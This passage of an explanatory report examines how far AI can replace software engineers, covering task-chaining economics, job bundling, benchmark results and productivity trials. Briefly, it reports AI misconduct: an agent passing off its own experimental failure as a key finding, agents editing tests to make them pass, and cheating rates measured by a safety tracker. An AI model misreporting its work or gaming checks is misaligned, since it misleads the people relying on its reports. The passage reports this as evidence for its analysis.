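The saving comes at the price of reliability, since the chain succeeds only if every step does. When it fails, the person sends the work back and checks the next attempt. If one check takes time *t* and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*, the expected time is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_k}$$

Suppose the ten engineers' work consists of ten steps, each of which used to take one person's full time. AI can do seven of them, and one check of its work also takes one person's full time. If the seven steps are adjacent and AI never fails, one person can check them all together while three do the other steps by hand, so the work takes four people, as before.

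Now suppose the three human steps fall between the seven that AI can do, splitting them into three pairs and a single step. Each pair needs its own check. Checking the single step takes as long as doing it, so AI saves no time on it. The company needs seven people, even though the AI and the share of exposed work are the same.

The next table also accounts for failures. It assumes that the company always picks the cheapest mix of chains and manual work, that demand is fixed, and that there is no on-call rota.

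| Success rate per step | Engineers needed, seven AI steps in a row | Engineers needed, the same steps split up |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 4.1 | 7.1 |

When AI does several steps in a row, a company gains a great deal as the AI's success rate rises from 70% to 90%. If human steps come between the AI steps, the company misses much of that gain, however good the AI gets. Some of these interruptions are part of the work, such as a phone call to the customer halfway through. Others come from rules the company made when people did everything, such as requiring a manager's signature between design and coding, and the company could move those to the end.

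A firm can even save time by giving AI a step that people do better. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, which take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. AI succeeds 95% of the time on the first step, but checking its work takes as long as doing the step by hand. It succeeds only 30% of the time on the second step and 90% on the third, where a check takes 4 units. If the firm judges each step separately, people do the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the total falls to 15.6, even though the whole chain succeeds on only about one attempt in four. If a person did the second step, the firm would again have to spend at least 25 units on the first, either doing it by hand or checking AI's work.

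Small gains in AI quality can therefore have sudden effects. In another of their examples, a two-step job costs 14 units by hand. Once AI quality passes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the firm uses AI for the easy step only. At about 0.92, it hands over both steps as a chain. The cost falls from 14 to a little over 10 as quality rises from 0.5 to 0.92, then to 4 as quality reaches 1. A firm that judged AI by its returns at 0.9 would have underestimated the savings from further improvement.

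All this depends on quick, reliable checks. In the basic model, checking seven steps takes no longer than checking one, and the person always notices a failure. Demirer and colleagues say that their argument survives if longer chains take somewhat longer to check, but the numbers change a good deal. If each extra step added half a person's time to the check, the ten-person company with its AI steps in a row would need seven engineers instead of four, even if the AI never failed. Anyone who has reviewed a very large code change will find it more realistic to assume that longer chains take longer to check. A failure that reaches customers' records also does more harm than the time lost to another try.

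### Do companies already use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two data sets. The first covers 872 occupations from O\*NET. They used human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues to mark which tasks AI could speed up, and Anthropic's analysis of millions of conversations with Claude to mark which tasks people already gave to AI. O\*NET doesn't record the order of the tasks, so they had GPT-5-mini order them. The second data set, the Process Classification Framework, lists 13,482 steps in 525 business processes, such as procurement, in the order in which practitioners perform them. This order is more trustworthy, but the data set has no AI labels, so the researchers matched each step to the most similar O\*NET task. After matching, only 4% of the steps counted as done with AI.

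In both data sets, steps done with AI sit next to each other more often than they would by chance. These runs of adjacent AI steps average only 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, so most AI use there is still one step at a time.

When similar tasks appear in different occupations, a task is also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it is. This figure allows for differences between types of work; without that adjustment, it is about 11 points. The effect disappears for tasks two places away.

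The evidence on scattering is mixed. In business processes where the exposed steps are more scattered, AI is used for a smaller share of those steps. Across the O\*NET occupations, the effect is close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues reported the effect at the level of jobs in an earlier abstract, so the later version makes a weaker claim. They suggest that a task order guessed by a language model is too rough for the test, which is plausible because a few misplaced tasks are enough to break up a run of exposed ones.

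These associations do not show that chaining caused anything. The labels also describe what people typed into a chatbot up to early 2025, before agents could work for days. They do not describe how firms organised production. If the model is right, data from 2026 should show much longer runs.

### Jobs that are hard to take apart

A company that wants to go from ten engineers to four must also be able to split jobs into the tasks AI does and the tasks people do. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that the difficulty of splitting them matters a great deal, because employers pay for jobs, not tasks. In their model a job has two tasks. AI either helps the worker with one of them while she keeps both, or does that task by itself while a person does only the other. When the tasks are easy to separate (a weak bundle), the firm narrows the job, and employment falls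 if demand responds little to price. When they are hard to separate (a strong bundle), the worker stays and AI improves her performance.

*The task is not the job*, an essay by Garicano in Silicon Continent, compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks, who work with the same ledgers. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The US now has 1.6 million of them, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts 5% more by 2034, but 6% fewer bookkeeping clerks. A clerk records transactions, a task that is easy to separate from other work. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and is legally liable for it. The law requires that signature, a protection most software engineers don't have.

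Radiology is the other common example. A Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance summary of a July 2026 talk by Garicano notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that radiologists would lose their work, and that radiology is now among the best-paid specialties and is hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide the hard cases. The LessWrong post *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* objects that several peculiarities of the specialty make it a poor guide, and disputes that a good bedside manner is beyond AI. Both points are fair, and one job that survived ten years of weaker AI does not show much about engineers in 2026.

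Engineering contains both kinds of bundle. Garicano describes an autonomy threshold, the point at which AI stops assisting with a piece of work and takes it over, which is higher for messier work. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* says AI is already crossing that threshold for a coder writing a function in a well-specified program. According to the talk, tasks stay bundled when people need to act at the same time, when knowledge from one task helps with another, or when an employer can only judge the results jointly. All three conditions apply to an engineer who answers an alarm at night. She must act quickly, she relies on what she learned while building the program, and if it fails again nobody can easily tell whether the repair or the original code was to blame.

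Doing one task can give a worker knowledge that speeds up another, so automating the first may save no time. In an example quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell imagines a programmer who spends half her time coding and half debugging. If AI takes over the coding and she debugs code she didn't write half as fast as her own, debugging fills her whole day and AI has saved her nothing. Trammell thinks a recent paper by Shen and Tamkin found roughly this effect.

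In the ten-person team, people still do 30% of the old work. If they do it at half their former speed because they no longer know the code, it takes 60% of the team's original hours, and *L* is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The company then needs seven engineers. It needs all ten if they work at a third of their former speed. The loss of speed may be temporary, or AI may offset it by explaining the code, but a manager who counts only the hours saved on coding will miss it.

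Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) concludes that automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the others. *Automation Learning and Career Dynamics* (2026), an Atlanta Fed working paper, models whole careers, in which workers acquire skill through the tasks they perform and some later become managers. In the model, an economy can settle into a state with much learning or one with little, and cheaper automation makes people better off in the first and worse off in the second.

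Sometimes a firm redraws the jobs and keeps only the best-paid ones. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a strong bundle can protect the top job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. In the invoicing company, the senior engineer who approves the rounding rules might stay and the junior who wrote them might go. The firm still has to combine the remaining tasks into jobs. Demirer and colleagues point out that a worker is paid for her scarcest skill all day, even when she isn't using it. A professor wipes her own blackboard because finding a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saves. AI makes broad jobs cheaper by reducing the skills a worker needs, and narrow jobs cheaper by easing the hand-offs between people, so their model doesn't predict whether firms will make jobs broader or narrower.

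### When whole jobs go at once

Almost every mechanism in this section that protects jobs stops doing so at some point, and employment can then fall steeply. In the example of the ten-person company with fixed demand and a rota of six, suppose AI improves over a year until it can do 85% of the work instead of 70%. By the formula the company needs 2.5 people, but it still employs six to cover the rota. An observer might well conclude from the unchanged headcount that AI cannot replace engineers. If AI then becomes good enough to handle the alarms, the company needs only 2.5 people, and the other three or four jobs disappear at once.

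The O-ring model behaves in the same way. Each automated task makes the remaining ones more valuable until there are none left. Imas adds that firms have more reason to invest in automating a job's last task. If a firm spends 10 million dollars to automate one task, it saves the entire wage if that task was the last one, but it still has to pay the worker if 19 others remain. Firms should therefore try hardest to automate jobs that consist of few tasks, so Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores. A reader of the essay concluded that office workers will become more and more valuable until they suddenly stop being valuable.

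The incentive to automate an engineering job's remaining tasks grows as other people automate the rest. A job that now has twenty parts may have one expensive part left in a few years, which would give a software supplier a strong reason to automate it. Trammell's model supports this, since automating the second half of a linked group of tasks adds more than automating the first half. Demirer and colleagues also prove that once the cheapest arrangement of neighbouring steps assigns a step to AI, making AI more reliable at that step never returns it to people.

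*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* reaches a harsher result with a simpler model. It compares the cost of using a person and an AI for a given task, including the cost of the risks each brings. Unless a rule requires some human share, the cheapest choice is to give the whole task to whichever costs less, so a tiny change in cost can shift all of it from one to the other. Once an AI-only arrangement is optimal, it stays optimal if AI's costs never rise, human costs stay the same and switching costs almost nothing. But switching is rarely almost free, and the model takes the task as given, leaving out the dependence between tasks that the O-ring and chaining models address. Its conclusion therefore applies more safely to a task than to a job.

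Machines may also learn across tasks as people do. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which data from tasks that machines already do makes them better at those tasks and widens the range of tasks they can take on. Even where the economy becomes fully automated in this model, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly, as a power law over time. If it halved between year 10 and year 20, for example, it would not halve again until year 40. A single occupation could still change quickly, because the result is about all tasks together.

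Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, uses a heading to ask when humans become horses. Railways gave horses more work, because goods had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in the United States kept growing into the 1910s. Then lorries and tractors took over the rest of the job. Horses could not learn to do anything else, so the comparison makes the pessimists' case look stronger than it is, but it does show that a long period of rising demand is a poor guide to what comes after it.

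Automatic telephone switching dates from the late nineteenth century, yet the US telephone company AT&T only began to replace its operators on a large scale around 1920 and did not finish until the 1970s. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the delay to how closely connecting calls was tied to other tasks in the business. The company had to change those tasks too, and for a long time this was profitable only in large markets. A companion study of US cities by the same economists found that when a city did switch over, most of its operator jobs disappeared. Young women who would later have become operators mostly found other work, such as secretarial or restaurant jobs, but the women who were already operators were more likely to end up in worse-paid jobs or out of work.

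## How much engineering work can AI finish without help?

The example of the ten-engineer company assumed that AI could do 70% of the work. Several groups have tried to measure the real share by giving a model a professional task, letting it work without help, and comparing the result with what they would accept from a person. The best scores range from 12% to more than 80%, largely because the groups choose different tasks and define "accept" differently.

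### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round of Epoch AI's test of AI models on work its own staff do. The round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new hire, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help.

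None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the requirements on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, even though the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of general ability. Their predecessors had led in October, tied at 65%, so Anthropic's score rose 17 points in a few weeks while OpenAI's did not change. With so few tasks, some of that difference may be chance. Two Claude models did meet Epoch's lower standard, the quality it would accept from a contractor, when they analysed a data centre.

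The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Hong and colleagues describe a task from the October round in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. Most of the experiment may have been fine, but anyone who acted on the report would have been misled. In November the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any company that hopes to have agents check their own work.

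Epoch is a research group, so only some of the tasks resemble an engineering team's work. The models did best on those, which were clearly defined coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgement. An engineering firm that ran the same exercise might therefore get higher scores. Epoch's staff wrote the tasks and marked the answers, and they have an obvious stake in the outcome, but they publish enough of the bad charts and botched experiments to show readers why they rejected that work.

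### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Software already has an equivalent of the employee standard. In an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and improve, outsiders propose changes and a maintainer decides whether to merge them into the shared code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) around that decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that existing benchmarks have shown that models can write correct code, and that the open question is whether they can write good code.

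Each task gives the agent a copy of a real project and one issue, such as a bug report, to resolve alone. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a short review of the benchmark, the agent's change must pass tests that the agent never saw and satisfy criteria written by maintainers. These criteria cover whether the change does what the issue asked, breaks nothing else, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

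Cognition released a second version, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026. Fable 5.2 had the best score on it, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November. Anthropic chose which models to compare, but OpenAI's figures don't suggest that it picked a flattering set. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the two companies' best models score similarly on most of the benchmarks OpenAI showed at the launch of GPT-6.2, though OpenAI's costs much less.

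The 49.1% comes from tasks that Cognition selected for difficulty (the main set in version 1.1 holds the 100 hardest), so it is not the share of all engineering changes that AI can make. An ordinary week at the invoicing company includes many easy changes, such as correcting spelling mistakes and updating version numbers. Epoch AI concluded that there was not enough information to judge the quality of version 1.1. The agent also starts from a written issue, after somebody has talked to the customer and worked out that she wants a second figure at the bottom of the page.

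Earlier benchmarks graded work only with automated tests, and the choice of grader matters a lot. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from projects in the programming language Python, a change counts as correct if the tests pass. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have turned down roughly half. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about two thirds. METR adjusted for this, so the "half" is relative to the acceptance rate for human work. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and today's would surely do better.

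### Freelance projects and office documents

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed the Remote Labor Index, which covers much more than code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 projects, worth $600 each on average, from 358 verified freelancers. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

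Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The three newest models worked under generous conditions. Each had a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back, because the agents doing the work rated it too highly.

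The most useful result for a company is that an automated judge accepted too much work from newer models. The Center for AI Safety built the judge, an AI agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers tuned it on older models until its overall acceptance rate matched that of human judges. On GPT-5.5, which was not used in the tuning, it accepted 17.9% of projects where people accepted 6.3%, and on Opus 4.8 it accepted 18.8% where people accepted 8.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that it was a crude, misshapen block. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can track progress, but a company that used it to accept work would have let through two to three times as many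 projects as human judges did.

Most of these projects have nothing to do with engineering, and the Center for AI Safety itself says that models finish some coding work in minutes. The invoicing company can learn very little from a model's failure to transcribe music or animate a tree surgeon's advertisement.

AI does far better on OpenAI's GDPval. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote its tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average and in a few cases several weeks. Other professionals compare the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. In autumn 2025 the best model scored just under 50%, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. By March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since moved to a second, internal version of GDPval.

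OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". At about the same time, Hong published her finding that Astra met no employee standard at Epoch. Both can be true, because in GDPval an expert judges which of two finished documents is better, and the better one can still need an afternoon's corrections. GDPval also supplies the files needed for each task. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go with real usefulness, but conclude that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do all the work of a profession.

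The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks GDPval measures the wrong occupations. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) leave out government, property and insurance and concentrate on fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance and software engineering. When GDPx launched on 2 November, the best model scored 12%. Three weeks later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first over all 206 tasks but called it bad at software engineering in the same headline. Its overall average was therefore a poor guide for anyone choosing a model for engineers.

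### How long a task can be

METR's best-known measure expresses difficulty in time. The 50% time horizon of a model is the length of task, counted in the hours a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success has the form

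$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. With β equal to 1, it would succeed on 82% of half-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour ones.

The horizon is often misread as a measure of how long an agent can keep running. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

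METR can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had already acknowledged in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that the set held few tasks that were hard for the newest models. The measure that people quote most often in arguments about engineers is therefore unreliable for tasks longer than about two working days.

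*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth up to that point at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the tenfold rate, time horizons double about every three and a half months. The post predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027.

METR lists reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do an engineer's full day of work. The people it times are new to the task, so somebody who knew the program would need less than eight hours. The tasks are also cleaner than real work, with a clear goal and a score a computer can calculate. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it.

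Outside coding, task length may not be the right measure of what AI can do. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as projects get longer. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at the research group MIT FutureTech, had workers evaluate AI output on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations, collecting more than 17,000 evaluations. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a small set of tasks. Instead, AI's ability rose steadily across a wide range of work. If engineering follows that pattern, a company that tests AI on its own tasks every few months should get some warning before AI can do them.

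### Many changes to one program

All of these tests end when the AI delivers one piece of work. But the invoicing team will change the same program hundreds of times, and each change has to leave it ready for the next. Several 2026 benchmarks test this, and Siddiqi's example of agents that did far worse once the software had to keep evolving comes from one of them.

The SWE-CI benchmark uses 100 stretches of history from real projects, each covering an average of 233 days and 71 successive changes. The agent has to update the old version to match the later one over many rounds, and graders check in each round whether anything that used to work has broken. Most models avoided breaking anything in fewer than a quarter of the cases, and only two versions of Claude Opus did so in more than half. In SlopCodeBench, the agent writes a program and then has to extend its own code as new requirements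 arrive. None of the 11 models finished a single problem from beginning to end, and in most runs the code became more repetitive and more tangled.

These are the closest we have to tests of Naur's claim about programs whose original programmers have left, and so far they support it. But the models tested date from early 2026 or before, and several newer versions have been released since. SWE-CI also grades code only by running tests, so an agent that left behind messy but working code would not be penalized until the mess made a test fail.

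Epoch AI's July 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief* reports mixed results. In the MirrorCode benchmark, AI has to rebuild entire programs, which can take a human engineer weeks, and the best result was 56%. The scale is impressive, but the original program settles every question about what the new one should do, and product teams have no such reference. In EBR-bench, models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, and Epoch AI found little evidence that they improve with experience. A board game is quite different from software engineering, but an agent with the same limitation would need good notes to make up for what an engineer in her third year on an invoicing program has learned about which changes tend to go wrong.

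Researchers test AI on replays of old project histories because nobody would still be using the models by the end of a three-year test. The replays leave out customers changing their minds, passwords expiring on weekends, and audits.

### Why 97% may not be enough

Suppose an agent makes small changes to the invoicing program and gets 97% of them right. Whether the company can stop checking depends on what the other 3% cost. If *p* is the chance of a failure, *v* the time it takes to check one change and *C* the time it takes to put right a failure that nobody caught, skipping the check saves time only when

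$$p \times C < v, \quad \text{or} \quad C < \frac{v}{p}$$

If AI gets 97% of changes right and a check takes 15 minutes, checking saves time only when a mistake would take more than 15 / 0.03 = 500 minutes to fix, a little over eight hours. A button in the wrong colour takes ten minutes to fix, so nobody should check buttons. Wrong euro amounts on a thousand invoices would take weeks to sort out, so somebody should check every change to the rounding rule. That would still be true if AI got 99% of changes right, which would raise the limit to 25 hours. The same average success rate can therefore be high enough for unattended work on one task but not on another.

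On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company could recognise the reliable third in advance, it could hand those tasks over for good, and even an agent with an average score of 50% would do useful work alone.

*Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, tests how reliably AI models answer questions that people find easy. Its 544 questions were built from ones that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right on repeated tries and on close variants. So for roughly one question in ten, a model that answered correctly once could not be relied on to answer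 the same question or a close variant correctly again. If the models had always missed the same 3% of questions, the score would hardly have changed, and users could have learned to avoid those questions.

Errors in perceiving images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters less for code than for judging whether an invoice looks right on the page. The questions were also chosen because a model had answered them wrongly, so the exam probably understates how consistent AI is on ordinary easy questions. Still, a company usually has to decide whether to trust an agent after a trial that runs each task once or twice, and such a trial would show the 97% but not the 86%.

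Some failures are harder to catch because the agent hides them. For example, an agent told to make the tests pass can change the tests instead of repairing the program. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Fable 5.2 with 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If those rates carried over to a team that gives its agent 50 tasks a week, Fable 5.2 would cheat about twice a week and Astra about twice every five weeks. They may well not carry over, since Gray Swan designed the scenarios as safety tests and not as a sample of office work.

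The formula above takes the cost of a failure as given, but cheating tends to raise it, because a change with altered tests looks finished and people find the fault late. Low cheating rates don't rule out other problems, since a model could break few rules in 25 scenarios and still annoy its users daily. Mowshowitz considers Astra, Gray Swan's best performer, very good at producing what an AI grader will like but poor at working out what the user wanted, so it often drifts into doing something else. He bases this mainly on users' reactions.

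### Are the tests too harsh or too kind?

Nearly all of these tests are harsher than a workplace in one respect, because they give the AI one attempt, little background and nobody to ask. METR declined to treat its result on unmergeable changes as a basic limit of the agents, since a human developer would have read the maintainer's comments and tried again. Real teams give agents plenty of help. By Google DeepMind's own count in October 2026, people steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes there. A test that forbids questions is right only for checking the claim that a company needs no engineers. It will understate how much labour a company could save, because an engineer who spends two minutes answering an agent's question has not done the agent's work.

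Few of the tests measure how ordinary employees would score under the same rules. A new hire at Epoch with one attempt and no chance to ask questions would presumably have some work sent back too. The maintainers rejected a third of the human changes they saw, which suggests that professional standards are less fixed than a percentage makes them look.

The other distortions make AI look more capable than it is. In a benchmark, somebody has already chosen the task, described it and collected the files. Of the seven stages that the euro invoice went through, FrontierCode covers coding, testing and some of the design, and none of these benchmarks covers release or operation. Model makers know the benchmarks and, as Hong and colleagues point out, sometimes train models to do well on them. Automated graders can also overstate AI's performance, sometimes by a lot.

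Benchmarks probably understate how well AI would make a single, well-specified change in a team that answers its questions. They overstate how well it would maintain a product over several years, and only benchmarks with many successive changes come close to measuring by how much.

People who use the newest models all day are often more impressed than you would expect from the scores. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, used more than 20 billion tokens (word fragments) on practical tasks, and called it one of a class of "fully capable AI Engineers". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Neither ran a controlled test, but both allowed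 the model more than one attempt and chose work they cared about.

The gap is closing quickly wherever it has been measured more than once. The best rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months. Another sixfold rise would bring it to 100%, but that would probably take longer because the remaining projects are presumably harder. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. In one, the agent had to move an article from Google Docs to two websites and had trouble with the footnotes. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he estimated a 10% chance that AI could do that whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. By October, Epoch had begun giving AI one kind of task, making its basic charts, but the jump from 65% to 82% in November did not lead it to hand over any others.

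## How much more do teams deliver when AI writes most of the code?

In most companies engineers and agents work together, so benchmarks of what AI can finish alone don't show how much more a team delivers. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, with engineers reviewing the result. If writing code were Google's only constraint, engineers who now write a quarter of it could be delivering four times as much. Most measured increases in delivery are far smaller, though many of the measurements predate current agents.

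### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to choose at random who may use AI. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server. Those who had GitHub Copilot, which at the time only suggested the next few lines, took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. In later experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those who received Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague has to approve), and the less experienced developers gained most.

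In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, AI slowed developers down. Sixteen experienced contributors to large open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer.

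These developers knew their projects very well, so the AI had less to contribute, and they accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. They used tools from early 2025 that are long out of date, so the 19% figure is almost useless for judging the effect of AI in 2026. The finding that they misjudged their own speed is more durable.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

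Some people announced this as an 18% productivity gain, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that METR itself called the data unreliable. METR does think developers were faster with AI by early 2026, probably by more than it measured. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found an overall gain of 6%, with gains between 5% and 25% depending on the task and the developer. Under assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high figure, the average gain was 20%.

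### Why the trials became hard to run

METR had trouble recruiting for the second trial because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One of the original sixteen hesitated to take part again because "I really like using AI!", and another participant compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore missed many of the people who expected the most from AI.

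The trial also missed many of the tasks on which AI would save the most time. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and eight ordinary two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5%. Together they take 36 hours by hand and 17.2 with AI, a saving of 52%. If she submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial records a saving of 5%.

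Reported task times also became unreliable, because a developer who starts an agent, reviews something else for forty minutes and then spends five minutes on the agent's result could report either five minutes or forty-five. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that everybody must do. It could also randomly assign developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but the keenest AI users would have even more reason not to take part.

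### Felt speed and useful speed

In a METR (2026) survey on AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, which means taking 67% less time. In METR's trial, even the optimistic end of the range for returning developers was 38% less time. The trial excluded some of the most enthusiastic users, so the truth may lie somewhere between the two figures.

The respondents estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2, much less than their speed. AI changes which tasks people take on. An engineer at the invoicing company might build an internal dashboard in an afternoon that would have taken her two weeks by hand. She has worked about twenty times as fast, but she would never have spent two weeks on it, so the company gains only what the dashboard is worth, which may be very little. The same applies to the 20-hour task in the trial.

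When asked about different dates, the respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. METR suspects that they had its earlier results in mind, which suggests that people perceive somewhat smaller gains when they remember how wrong such perceptions can be.

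### What the AI companies find

Google and Anthropic use AI in their engineering more than almost anyone and have reason to measure whether it speeds them up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) adds that Google's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

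Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an essay on the limits of self-improving AI, puts AI's share of Google DeepMind's code changes at 91.3% in September. But only 11.9% of merge requests (also called pull requests) were autonomous, meaning that the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. People steered or contributed to the other 88.1%, so they were involved in most changes even though AI wrote 91% of them. The 88.1% figure is a poor measure of how much human labour was left, because it counts a change that an engineer approved after three short messages the same as one that she half rewrote.

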